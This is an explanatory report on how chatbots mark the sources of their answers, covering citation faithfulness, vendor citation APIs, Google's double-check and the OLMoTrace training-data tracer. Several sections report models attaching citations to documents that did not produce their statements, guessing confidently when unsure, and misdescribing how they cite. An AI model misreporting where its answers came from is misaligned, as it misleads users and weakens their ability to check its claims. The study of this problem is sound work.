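# Marking the sources of AI-generated text in chat interfaces: methods, evidence from users, and incentives

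## Where the text of an AI answer comes from and what a mark can say about it

A source mark is any visible sign in a chatbot's answer, such as a citation, label or colour, that gives the reader some information about where part of the text came from. Chatbots run on large language models, programs trained on a very large body of writing to continue a text. Their answers mix material from that training, from web pages or files, and from what the user has just typed. Without marks, all of it appears in the same typeface and tone.

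Suppose a user writes that they will be in Harnwick, an invented town, on Tuesday and asks whether the town museum will be open. The system searches the web, finds the museum's opening-hours page and replies with four sentences.

| Sentence in the answer | Where its content came from |
|---|---|
| You will be in Harnwick on Tuesday. | The user's message |
| The museum does not open on Tuesdays. | The page the system found |
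| The building was once a convent. | The model's training |
| Wednesday would be a better day to visit. | An inference from the user's date and the page, helped by general knowledge |

The Wednesday sentence has no single source. It draws on the user's date for the original plan and on the page for the reason to avoid Tuesday. It also assumes that a museum which lists Tuesday as its closing day opens on Wednesday, which is stated in neither place. An accurate label would have to name both sources and the assumption, or call the sentence an inference.

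A span is the stretch of text that carries one mark. In the table each span is a sentence, but it could also be a phrase or a paragraph. Retrieval means searching for documents and adding them to the model's input before it answers. The context is everything the model receives for that answer: the developer's instructions, the user's messages, uploaded files and retrieved pages. Model knowledge is what the model can state from its training alone. The usual term in papers is parametric knowledge, after the parameters, or weights, that are set in training.

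### Why the finished text carries no record

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. Each step draws on the weights, which are billions of numbers that stay fixed while the model answers, and on the context plus whatever part of the answer already exists. From these the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. If c is the context, θ the weights and y₁ to yₙ the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

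P(y | c, θ) = P(y₁ | c, θ) × P(y₂ | y₁, c, θ) × … × P(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, c, θ)

Every factor depends on both c and θ. After "The museum does not open on", the retrieved page makes "Tuesdays" by far the most likely continuation, but the model still needs its weights to process the page and form an English sentence. After "The building was once a", the page doesn't help, and the high probability of "convent" comes almost entirely from the weights. A word's origin is therefore a matter of degree. The program also never chooses between the weights and the page, so there is no such choice to record. It outputs a list of token numbers, which the interface converts into words, and nothing attached to "convent" distinguishes its origin from that of "Tuesdays".

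Asking the model afterwards does not recover the missing record. If the user asks where the convent came from, the model replies with a source report, which is its own statement of where its answer came from. It generates this report token by token, as it did the answer. The report may be right, but it does not come from a log. The software around the model does keep a list of the documents it placed in the context, so it can show the reader which pages might have contributed. The list does not show which sentences, if any, each page contributed to.

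### Origin, support, confidence and authorship

A mark, such as a small number or a patch of colour, can convey four different things about a span of text, and readers may mistake one for another.

Origin is what caused the model to write the span. Researchers can investigate it with an ablation, in which they remove part of the context, such as one page, and measure how the probability of the answer changes. Measuring how much each part of the context contributed is called context attribution. Support means that a document backs up the span, whether or not the model used that document. Anyone who can read both can judge support without knowing anything about the model. Confidence is the system's estimate of how likely the span is to be right. Authorship is whether a human or an AI composed the words.

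The four can easily differ in the museum example. Suppose the search had also returned a local history page that mentions the convent, and that the model would have written the convent sentence anyway. The page then supports a sentence that it did not cause, and a citation to it would pass any check that compares the page with the sentence. The opposite happens when the model misreads a page. If the museum closes on Tuesdays only in winter and the user is travelling in July, the sentence about Tuesdays still originates in the page the model read, but that page does not support it.

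Neither of these determines confidence. A model trained on a hundred guidebooks that mention the convent may be very likely to get it right without consulting a document, while the opening hours may come from a page that the museum last updated years ago. The AI is the author of all four sentences, including the one whose content came from the user. If the answer had quoted the museum's page word for word, the author of those words would be whoever wrote the page. Authorship matters in practice once the user pastes the answer into an itinerary for friends and starts rewriting it.

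Citations are the most familiar mark, and readers can take one to mean either that a statement came from the cited document or that the document supports it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers using retrieved documents. In the paper, a citation is correct if the document supports the statement. It is faithful if, in addition, the model retrieved the document and the document had a causal effect on the statement. A citation to a document that merely agrees with the statement is therefore correct but not faithful.

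Wallat and colleagues illustrate this with a model that answers "Berlin" when a user asks for the capital of Germany. The model has two documents in its context, one that names Berlin as the capital and one that praises Berlin's night-life. If the model drew the answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is faithful. If the model answered from its own knowledge and then cited the first document because it agreed, the citation is correct but unfaithful, which they call post-rationalization. The two answers look identical on the screen. A reader could tell that the answer didn't come from the cited document only if the model had cited the night-life document instead and the reader opened it. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes the same risk as a misleading facade of credibility.

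Wallat and colleagues add that citations should appear where they are useful. In the museum answer, a citation is useful on the closing day, the one fact the user asked about, but not on the name of the town, which the user supplied.

Unfaithful citation occurs in practice. Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model Cohere trained to give cited answers, on real users' questions with five Wikipedia passages for each. They copied a short phrase from an answer into another passage and ran the question again. The model cited the altered passage in 12 percent of cases when it came from a random document, and in 57 percent when the model had previously identified the passage as relevant but not cited it.

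*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control run without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then pasted four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and the model cited the plot summary instead, although the Ledger article was still in the context. Citations moved to the passage with the planted words in 14.0, 14.8 and 9.1 percent of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9 percent on a set based on other web pages. Three further models, which other researchers had trained from the same base by rewarding correct answers, showed no improvement.

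These rates cannot be compared directly with the 57 percent because the models, the choice of phrase and the counting method all differ. The test also establishes less than the term "post-rationalization" suggests. A citation that jumps after four pasted words is following surface wording, so it is poor evidence of where the answer came from. But the jump does not prove that the answer came from the model's weights, because the model may well have drawn on the Ledger article and then attached the wrong citation number.

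### Trust, reliance and overreliance

Researchers measure the effect of marks on readers through trust and reliance, which are often confused. Trust is how far people say they believe an answer or a system, usually on a questionnaire, such as by rating the museum answer six out of seven for believability. Reliance is how far they act on it, such as by moving a train ticket to Wednesday. Either can occur without the other. For example, many people who say they distrust chatbots still won't call the museum to check the answer.

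Overreliance means acting on a wrong answer. If the museum has since changed its closing day to Wednesday, the user who bought the new ticket overrelied on the answer. People can also ignore a correct answer, so a mark that lowers reliance on everything is not clearly an improvement. A useful mark lowers reliance on wrong sentences more than on correct ones, for instance by getting the user to check the opening hours before buying the ticket.

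Wallat and colleagues argue that only faithful citations can lead to justified trust, and that unfaithful ones invite misplaced trust. That seems right for a reader who wants to know how the system reached its answer, as a doctor or a lawyer might. But to plan a visit, the museum visitor only needs a current page that supports the stated closing day, whether or not the model used it.

### Model knowledge without a mark

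The sentence about the convent is the hardest of the four to check. The user knows their own travel date, can open the museum's page and can follow the reasoning that leads to Wednesday. There is no page to open for the convent, and the sentence would look the same if the model had made it up.

How often models make things up in this situation varies enormously. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs a benchmark called AA-Omniscience that isolates model knowledge. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the set-up: the models answer short factual questions in fields such as law, health and software, with no documents and no tools, under an instruction to answer only if confident. The firm then calculates what it calls the hallucination rate:

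hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions left unanswered)

The formula excludes correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not have the right one. A rate of 50 percent does not mean that half of all its answers are wrong.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting and 55 percent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Three weeks earlier, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50 percent for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. All these figures come from a revised question set, described in the firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which removed questions that had become too easy,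 so they are not comparable with rates from before October 2026.

A reader may care more about the chance that a definite answer is wrong, which can be roughly estimated from the firm's other scores. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58 percent of the questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 11 percent of the remaining questions, or a little under 5 percent of the total, so about one in fourteen of its definite answers was wrong, leaving partly correct ones aside. Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48, which is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong. That score and its rate of 50 percent imply that it got about 65 percent of the questions correct and 17 percent wrong, so roughly one in five of its definite answers was wrong.

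The firm chose these questions to be hard, and a chatbot with a search tool could have looked up many of the answers. Errors about the history of a well-known building should be rarer. On the other hand, few users tell a chatbot to answer only when it is sure.

Models guess partly because of how developers score them. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) argues that tests which give credit for right answers and no penalty for wrong ones encourage a model to attempt every question. On such a test, a guess with a one-in-five chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while declining to answer earns nothing. The firm's own index deducts a point for each wrong answer, so the same guess loses 0.6 points on average.

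A mark showing that the convent sentence comes from model knowledge would direct the user to the only statement without a source page, though it would not make the sentence any truer. This would work only if the system could reliably detect model knowledge, which is difficult.

### Early requests for marks

People were asking for something of this kind soon after chatbots became popular. In May 2023, after a lawyer cited cases in court that ChatGPT had invented, the programmer Simon Willison proposed adding warnings "visually distinct from the regular output" (Willison 2023, *ChatGPT should include inline tips*). One of his mock-ups placed a note above an answer about current trends, saying that the model had no internet access and that its training data ended in September 2021. He had noticed that ChatGPT's own warnings appeared only on some attempts. He avoided the first person in his notes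 because he wanted them to be commentary on the output and not seem to come from the model. By July of that year, Anthropic's Claude was displaying a similar note when a user asked it to summarise a link it could not visit. Such notes cover a whole answer, so in the museum example a single note would apply equally to all four sentences.

An undated request on OpenAI's user forum, *Tagging AI Responses Outside Training Data*, went further and proposed three tiers: no tag for well-known material from training, a suggestion to verify for inferences, and a strong warning where the model had little data or no direct reference. These tiers combine origin and confidence. The Wednesday sentence would be tagged as an inference, although it is about as reliable as the opening hours it is inferred from. The convent sentence would get no tag if it counted as well known. If the system instead tagged everything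 outside the training data, as the request's title suggests, the opening hours would get the warning, although they are the only sentence in the answer with a page to check.

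## Citations and Google's coloured check in commercial chatbots

The language model does only part of the work of producing the small link after a sentence in a chatbot's answer. A search tool finds pages, software splits them into labelled passages, the model writes a label into its answer, more software turns the label into a link, and the interface displays it. OpenAI's *Citation Formatting*, a guide for developers building on its models, covers most of these steps, and the museum answer can serve as an example of how one citation passes through them.

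### From search result to link

The model has nothing to cite unless it first runs a search. OpenAI's current interface lets the model decide whether to search, and OpenAI's reasoning models can also open a page and look for something inside it. For the museum question, the model might search for "Harnwick museum opening hours" and get back the opening-hours page.

Software then divides the page into units that the model can cite. A unit may be a whole document, a block of about a paragraph, or a range of lines. OpenAI recommends blocks for most systems, because line ranges are harder for the model and whole documents are less useful to the reader. The software adds each unit to the context with an ID such as "turn0file1", where the first number identifies the call to the search tool and the second identifies the result within that call.

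The model now writes its answer and adds a marker after "The museum does not open on Tuesdays". The marker consists of a rare character, the word "cite", the ID and a closing character. The model predicts the marker token by token, including the ID, just as it predicts the words. OpenAI advises developers to keep to this format because its models were trained on very similar markers. Unfamiliar formats lead to more errors, especially on hard tasks and at low effort settings.

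Models sometimes write the number of the wrong document, or of one that does not exist. Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *C2-Cite*, suspect that the cause lies in training on general text, where a number in brackets is a generic placeholder with no fixed link to any document. Their remedy changes how the model represents the marker. Inside a language model each token corresponds to a vector, which is a long list of numbers. For the marker of document i, Yu and colleagues replace the usual vector with the average of the vectors e₁ to e_N of the document's own N tokens:

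cᵢ = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N) / N

As the model writes, a small classifier predicts at each step whether a word or a citation comes next. For a citation, the system converts the model's internal state at that point into a vector z and compares it with the vector of every retrieved document:

P(cite document i) = exp(cᵢ · z) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ · z)

These probabilities cover only documents that are present, so this step cannot select a nonexistent one. On ALCE, a standard test of cited answers, the system beat the best earlier method by an average of 5.8 percent on citation quality and 17.4 percent on correctness. The system still selects documents by resemblance, so it could cite one that did not contribute to the sentence.

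After the model writes the answer, a program scans it for markers, looks up each ID in the list of retrieved pages and replaces the marker with a link. OpenAI's sample code ignores markers whose IDs have the wrong form, and the lookup would catch an ID that matches no page. But if the model has put the ID of the local history page after the sentence about Tuesdays, the link will work but lead to the wrong page. OpenAI tells developers to validate citations before displaying them, but developers have to build a separate check for whether the page supports the sentence.

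Chatbots and search products display sources differently. OpenAI requires developers who display web results to show citations as prominent, clickable links. ChatGPT also has a Sources button that opens an overlay of links with the websites' icons, according to Android Authority. Google's chatbot, Gemini, places links in the text or behind a Sources button, but some answers have neither, according to Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps*. In October 2026 Google announced more inline links in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, and in AI Mode, its conversational search (Gangwar, *Google is making it easier for you to find the websites*, 2026).

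In the museum answer, this process would probably link only the sentence about the closing day. The other three sentences lack a link for different reasons, and the model can also omit a marker from a sentence it took from a page. The reader cannot tell these cases apart, so a missing link does not reliably show that a sentence came from the model's own knowledge.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google return to developers

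Many chatbots run on another company's model, and what they can easily show about sources depends on what that company's API returns. Anthropic's *Citations* mainly covers documents the developer supplies. OpenAI uses one format for citing web pages and another for citing files, and Google returns citations to pages its search engine finds.

| Interface | Place in the answer | Source | Passage from the source |
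|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, supplied documents | A separate block of text for the cited claim | Document number and title, with a range of characters, pages or blocks | Yes, copied by software |
| OpenAI, web pages | Start and end positions | Address and title of the page | No |
| OpenAI, files | One insertion point | ID and name of the file | No |
| Google, web pages | Start and end positions | Address and title of the page | No |

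Anthropic's software splits plain text and PDFs into sentences before they reach Claude, the company's model. Claude can cite one sentence or several consecutive ones. Developers who want other units, such as list items, can divide the text themselves. To cite a passage, Claude writes a short marker that identifies it, and software copies the passage into the response. The quotation therefore matches the document, and Anthropic does not count the quoted words as model output. Claude may still cite the wrong passage for a claim.

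A claim may also have no citation. Anthropic advises developers who use Claude to extract data to check that every value has a citation, because the interface does not guarantee one. Scanned PDFs without extractable text cannot be cited. In the source code on Docs.rs for *claude-api 0.5.3*, a software library for working with Claude, a web search citation contains the quoted text and the page's address and title.

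OpenAI's web citations contain no text from the page, so to check the closing day, the reader has to open the link and find the relevant line. OpenAI's guide to web search says the two positions in the answer enclose the characters "where those sources were used", but its technical reference defines the end position as the last character of the citation itself. If the reference is right, the positions do not show how much of the preceding text the citation covers. Developers can also request a list of every page the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations.

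Google has two formats for citations. In the older one, called "grounding metadata", Google returns a numbered list of web sources and a list of segments of the answer, each matched to its sources by number. In an example about the 2024 European football championship, the first sentence is matched to one source and the next to two. The newer format attaches a page's address and title directly to a range of characters in the answer. Google's sample code for this format prints a line headed "Cited text" under each link, but it takes that text from Gemini's answer, not from the cited page. A developer who copied the sample into a product would display Gemini's sentence under a source's name, such as Al Jazeera's, and a reader could easily mistake it for a quotation.

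None of these formats controls how the model uses quotation marks in its answer. If a chatbot attributes the quotation "closed every Tuesday" to the museum's website, the model has generated those three words, even when a real link follows them.

The companies also promise different things. Anthropic describes its citations as passages that support each claim, which a reader can check by comparing the two. OpenAI refers to where sources "were used", which is a claim about the text's origin. Experiments with planted phrases by Wallat and colleagues and by Khan and Bhuyan indicate that a marker the model predicts cannot establish origin.

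### How often citations hold up

Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025) is a well-known audit of commercial tools. Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism chose ten articles from each of 20 news publishers. They gave an excerpt from each article to eight search tools, including ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini and Grok, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. The task was feasible because they used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

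Overall, the tools answered more than 60 percent of the queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37 percent for Perplexity to 94 percent for Grok-3. They rarely declined to answer, and the paid versions gave confidently wrong answers more often than the free ones. Some tools invented links or cited copies of articles on other websites. A licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company did not guarantee accurate citation.

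These rates do not apply to ordinary cited answers. The Tow Center asked the tools to identify the source of a given text, whereas someone who asks about museum hours wants a page that supports the answer. The query also asked for the web address in the reply, so a model could generate one token by token. An invented address is much less likely when software looks up an ID in a list of retrieved pages, but this does not make a link to the wrong page much less likely. Developers have also since replaced all the models in the test.

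Whether a cited passage supports the sentence is closer to what most readers need to know. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, measured this on four open models, two from Meta's Llama family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. The models answered 585 questions about long documents, with the whole document in the context each time, so a failed search could not explain a bad citation. Another model then judged the citations for each statement on two measures. Precision, P, is the share of cited passages that contain relevant information. Recall, R, is 1 if the cited passages together fully support the statement, 0.5 if they support it partly and 0 if they do not. The overall score combines them:

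F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

When the models had to cite individual sentences, their average scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.63. Correct citations padded with irrelevant ones can also produce a score of 0.5, so that score does not necessarily mean that half the citations are wrong. Wang and colleagues checked the judging model by rating 200 statements blind, and their F1 scores matched the model's exactly for 81 percent of them. The four models tested are much weaker than those behind leading chatbots in late 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to current products. The experiment was mainly meant to test the effect of changing the size of the passages.

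### Sentences or paragraphs

A citation to a single sentence seems easiest to check, but it can give inadequate evidence because a sentence often depends on its neighbours. For example, the museum's page might read, "The museum occupies the east wing. The wing closes on Tuesdays." Only the two sentences together establish that the museum closes on Tuesdays, so a model that cites just one has found the right place but not given enough evidence.

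Wang and colleagues divided the same documents into units of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences. Larger units naturally bring in more text, so they compared only statements for which a model had cited similar amounts:

amount cited = number of units cited × sentences per unit

This gave 16 comparisons, four models at four levels of cited text. Units of four to eight sentences, about a paragraph, gave the best citations in 12 comparisons, and larger units did in the other four. The smallest available unit was never the best. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, at eight to fifteen cited sentences, F1 rose from 0.37 with single sentences to 0.67 with units of eight. Moving from single sentences to the unit size with the best citations hardly changed the correctness of the answers, with shifts of −2.3 to +4.4 percent across the four models.

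The gain at eight to fifteen sentences is probably overstated. Within that range, a model working with eight-sentence units can have cited only one unit per statement, while a model working with single sentences cited almost ten on average. A model may cite many separate sentences when the evidence is hard to find or the statement is complicated, so the two groups of statements may differ in difficulty as well as in unit size. Sentence-level citation should work best for statements with a single cited sentence, but the controlled comparison leaves these out because larger units have no equivalent.

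In a simpler comparison that avoids this problem, Wang and colleagues chose the best unit size for each of the four sets of questions using half of the data, then applied it to the other half. F1 was 16 to 30 percent higher than with single-sentence units, depending on the model. The best size varied with the task. For the 70-billion-parameter model, in one range of cited text, summaries of government reports did best with 16-sentence units, while questions that required facts from separate articles did best with four-sentence units.

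Lenient scoring may account for part of even this gain, because a large unit counts as relevant if any sentence in it is relevant. Wang and colleagues reply that recall does not have this bias and usually peaks below the largest size, then falls. This shows that larger units are not always better, but not how much of the improvement between one sentence and a paragraph comes from lenient scoring.

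Wang and colleagues did not measure how long people take to check a citation. Their impression as annotators was that they often had to read beyond the cited text when units were one or two sentences long, and had to hunt for the relevant part when units reached sixteen. Together with the scores, this makes a paragraph a sensible default, in line with OpenAI's advice to cite blocks. A developer who uses Anthropic's interface could get the same effect by supplying documents already divided into paragraphs, though Wang and colleagues did not test Claude. A single sentence is still enough when it is complete in itself, such as a line of opening hours.

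### Sources found after the answer

A system can also write the answer without citations and look for sources afterwards. Yu and colleagues describe methods that trace a finished sentence back to a document through the model's internal signals, such as its attention patterns. These methods work on models not trained to cite, but they need a second stage of computation. Searching for pages that agree with the finished text takes less computation. A page found only in this later search cannot have caused the sentence, so a citation to it may be correct but cannot be faithful.

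Google introduced a check of this kind for the general public, called double-check, in 2023, when Gemini was still called Bard. The user pressed a button under an answer, and Google Search looked for pages that resembled or differed from the answer's statements. Microsoft's *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do*, a design example based on Gemini, lists the progress messages, from "Searching on Google" to "Check completed". Gemini then highlighted some of the statements in colour.

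Google explained in 2024 that a green highlight came with a link and meant that Search had found content likely to be similar to the statement. Orange meant that Search had found content likely to be different, or had found nothing relevant. Statements had no highlight if there was not enough information about them or if they were not meant to convey a fact. The check skipped code, tables and answers that drew on extensions, which connected Gemini to other services.

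Orange therefore covered two situations that call for different reactions. On the sentence about Tuesdays, it could mean that the museum's own page gave another closing day, which would be a good reason to change the travel plan, or that Search had found nothing about a small museum in Harnwick. The user had to click on the statement to find out which. Uncoloured text was also ambiguous, since it could be an uncheckable claim or a polite closing remark.

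Google warned that the page behind a green highlight was not necessarily what Gemini had used to write its response. Google's *Gemini Apps FAQ* added that the page might contradict Gemini and that web pages might themselves be wrong. Green therefore showed that a statement probably had support, but not where it came from or whether it was true, since a mistake copied across several websites could be highlighted as easily as a fact.

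Unlike ordinary citations, Google's coloured check could cover statements that came from the model's own knowledge. For the sentence about the convent, a search run after the answer was written could find the local history page for the user to read.

Whether double-check still exists in December 2026 is uncertain. Thoughts Brewing's *Gemini's Double-Check Response* (2026), a tutorial video from 19 May, demonstrates it in the menu under an answer. The video's description also shows how easily people misread the colours: it describes green as an exact match and orange as a page that differs from or contradicts the statement, but omits the case in which Search found nothing. By October, Google's help page covered only the Sources button, although a Google help index still listed the page under a heading that begins with "Double-check". Google's *Release Notes* from September 2025 to July 2026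 do not mention a removal. Google has evidently stopped explaining the feature on its help page, and may have withdrawn it without an announcement.

The Sources button opens a panel of links that may include web pages, the user's own files and, if the user has connected them, emails. Google describes these as sources and related content, so a link may lead to something Gemini drew on or merely something on the same topic. Unlike the coloured check, the panel does not use colour to show whether a page agrees with a given statement. Asking Gemini about the links is not reliable either, because Google warns in *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* that the chatbot can misrepresent how it works, including how it cites sources.

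## OLMoTrace: highlighting text that appears in the training data

In April 2025 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, launched OLMoTrace, which highlights passages of an answer that occur word for word in the model's training data and lists the documents that contain them. It works with Olmo, Ai2's own family of language models, in the Ai2 Playground, a public chat site. Inline citations and Google's coloured check lead to web pages or files, and neither searches the training data, which is where the sentence about the Harnwick convent came from.

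*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes the system as it runs on OLMo-2-32B-Instruct. OLMoTrace searches all of that model's training data, which contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, from the general web text of the first training stage to the example conversations of the last.

### Looking up a phrase in trillions of tokens

The answers in Liu and colleagues' speed test averaged 458 tokens. An answer that long contains about 105,000 spans, and scanning trillions of tokens for each one would take too long while the user waits. OLMoTrace therefore relies on an index that Ai2 prepares in advance. Its search engine, from *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024), is built around a suffix array. A suffix is everything from a given position to the end of a text, and a suffix array lists where each suffix starts, with the suffixes in alphabetical order.

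Suppose the entire training data consisted of the six words "the mill was once a convent". Sorting its suffixes gives this list:

| Suffix, in alphabetical order | Starts at word |
|---|---|
| a convent | 5 |
| convent | 6 |
| mill was once a convent | 2 |
| once a convent | 4 |
| the mill was once a convent | 1 |
| was once a convent | 3 |

The suffix array is the right-hand column: 5, 6, 2, 4, 1, 3. To look up a phrase, the software compares it with the suffix in the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain it, and repeats. If a phrase occurs several times in the text, its occurrences are next to each other in the list, so the software can count them by finding the first and the last. Each search halves the list at every step, so even an index of hundreds of billions of tokens takes only about 40 steps. (The real index sorts the tokens' ID numbers, not words.)

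Suppose the model answers, "The building was once a convent." OLMoTrace runs a search from each word of the answer onward. The full sentence is not in the training data, but the first search ends where it would fit alphabetically, between "once a convent" and "the mill was once a convent". The longest match must be with one of these two neighbours, so a single search is enough to find it. Here it is just the word "the". The search from "building" finds no match, and the search from "was" finds "was once a convent". The later searches find only "once a convent", "a convent" and "convent", which OLMoTrace drops because they lie inside the longer match.

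That leaves "the" and "was once a convent". In a real answer this step produces a great many spans, most of them dull, although OLMoTrace already rules out any that run past a full stop or a line break, or that begin or end in the middle of a word. To select the interesting ones, it multiplies together the frequencies of a span's tokens in the training data:

score(t₁ … tₙ) = p(t₁) × p(t₂) × … × p(tₙ)

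A low score means that a span is long, contains rare words, or both. If "the" makes up one token in twenty and "convent" one in a million, adding "the" to a span divides its score by 20, while adding "convent" divides it by a million. OLMoTrace keeps the lowest-scoring spans, up to a limit of 5 percent of the number of tokens in the answer, rounded up. The limit is 23 spans for an answer of 458 tokens and one for the six-word answer, so OLMoTrace keeps "was once a convent" and drops "the".

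For each remaining span, OLMoTrace retrieves up to ten passages from the training data, choosing at random if there are more. It joins overlapping spans into one highlight and combines passages from the same document. Finally, it ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that scores a document higher when it shares more words with the query, especially rare words. The query is the user's question plus the whole answer.

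The ranking also determines the colours. OLMoTrace sorts the documents into high, medium and low relevance and colours each highlight according to its most relevant document, with the strongest colour for high relevance. A strong colour therefore means that a matching document is on the topic of the conversation, though a reader used to Google's green highlight might wrongly assume that the sentence is likely to be true. Clicking on a highlight narrows the list to the documents that contain the highlighted text.

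Liu and colleagues found that OLMoTrace takes an average of 4.46 seconds to find the spans and retrieve the documents. It runs without the specialised chips that language models need, but its index takes up about 32 terabytes, at the 7 bytes per token given in *Infini-gram*. A later version of the engine, *Infini-gram mini* (2025), uses a compressed index.

### How relevant the documents are

To check the ranking, Liu and colleagues asked an expert to rate the first five documents for each of 98 conversations from Ai2's internal use of the models. A document scored 0 if it was about a different topic and 3 if it directly matched the subject and scope of the question. The top document averaged 1.90 and the first five averaged 1.43. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the same documents slightly lower, but its ratings mostly agreed with the expert's, so Liu and colleagues used its ratings to adjust the settings.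 Choosing spans by rarity instead of length, for example, raised the share of top documents that scored 2 or 3 from 57 to 64 percent.

With the final settings, 63 percent of top-ranked documents and 55 percent of the top five in each list reached that level. In more than a third of conversations, the top-ranked document was too general or off topic. No human rated the final version, and Liu and colleagues appear to have adjusted and scored the system on the same 98 conversations, so results on new ones may be somewhat worse.

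A document can also be relevant to an answer without supporting it. If a model wrote that "the building was once a convent", a web page that read "there is no evidence that the building was once a convent" would contain the model's words and address the same subject, but contradict the answer.

### What a match proves

A highlight means that the model's training data contains that string of words. When Olmo stated that the Space Needle in Seattle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", OLMoTrace found the phrase in at least ten documents. A user could open one, see the address of the original web page and judge whether to believe the page. Ai2 promoted the tool at its launch as a way to check facts and understand hallucinations. But Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the answer, evidence for it or citations. A matching document may be about an unrelated subject,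 as in the six-word example, where it is about a mill.

A match in the training data does not prove that the model needed the matching text to produce its output. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained small models and collected 50-token passages that the models could finish word for word when given the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40 percent of the passages, without the exact copies that OLMoTrace would have displayed. Some of these passages had near-copies elsewhere in the data, and others followed a predictable pattern, such as counting. When the researchers also deleted every passage that shared five or more consecutive tokens with the originals, the figure fell to about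 1 percent, so the training data as a whole still mattered a great deal.

Short matches often occur by chance. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2025) compared the output of leading 2024 models with ten terabytes of web text. Depending on the model, 7 to 15 percent of the output consisted of strings of at least 50 characters that also appeared online. People writing on the same kinds of task produced fewer such strings, but almost all texts, human or AI, shared at least one 30-character string with the web. The models' news articles overlapped with the web almost twice as much when they covered events from before the end of training as when they covered later events. Memory of the training data therefore contributes to the overlap, but roughly half of it remains when the model cannot have read about the event.

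Even rare phrases are weak evidence about a particular passage. Ai2's *Tracing distinctive language in AI-written text* (2026) describes a study in which Tuhin Chakrabarty of Stony Brook University and colleagues looked for expressions that appear in at most five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in infini-gram's copy of the web. Such expressions covered 41.6 percent of the text in top-selling self-published books with substantial AI-written text, and 37.2 percent in comparable books with none detected. The difference is statistically significant across hundreds of books, but Ai2 accepts that a match of this kind doesn't prove where a single phrase came from.

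A missing highlight is equally hard to interpret. If the model learned about the convent from a page that said "nuns lived here until 1790" but states the fact in entirely different words, OLMoTrace cannot connect its sentence to the page. A sentence may also have matches that OLMoTrace left out because other spans in the answer were rarer.

When a chatbot searches the web, OLMoTrace may also highlight text that the model took from a page it had just retrieved. For example, "The museum does not open on Tuesdays" may well also occur somewhere in the 4.6 trillion tokens of training data. Aerni and colleagues allowed for this by discounting text that also appeared in the user's prompt. OLMoTrace does not do this, so in the museum answer it might highlight the opening hours, and even the user's own travel date, as readily as the text about the convent.

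### Access to the training data

A developer needs a complete copy of the training data to build the index, because if part of it were missing, the lack of a match would not show that a phrase was absent from training. None of the companies behind the models Aerni and colleagues studied disclosed their data, so the researchers used web text as a substitute and describe their figures as lower bounds. Jiacheng Liu, the lead developer of OLMoTrace, told VentureBeat that companies unwilling to release their data could still run the tool internally. They could also show users the highlights without the documents, but users would have no page to check. Publishing the documents would expose any copyrighted or personal material in them.

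The tool, now spelled OlmoTrace, was still in use in 2026. Ai2 integrated it with the Olmo 3 models it released in November 2025, and in July 2026 described it as linking their output to matching training text. Ai2's marketing goes further than the research. Ai2's *Olmo 3* promises "full traceability back to training data" and says users can trace the model's behaviour to the data that produced it, but exact matching cannot show which data produced a behaviour.

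Researchers also infer influence from matching text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying language models, presents OLMoTrace matches under the heading "influential samples". One of its examples is a long Chinese sentence about a woman who reads about technology, psychology and history and takes programming classes. OLMoTrace found most of that sentence in Olmo's instruction-tuning data. A match that long is unlikely to be a coincidence, but OLMoTrace did not measure influence.

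### Estimating influence

Influence functions are designed to estimate the effect of a training document on an answer. They approximate how the model's error on the answer would change if training had given document m slightly more weight:

influence of m = −∇L(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(m)

L is the model's error on a piece of text, and its gradient, ∇L, shows how that error responds to small changes in each of the model's weights. H is a matrix that describes the curvature of the total training error, and so how far the weights would move. A negative result means that giving the document more weight in training would make the answer more likely. Unlike word-for-word matching, this method could in principle identify the page about the nuns.

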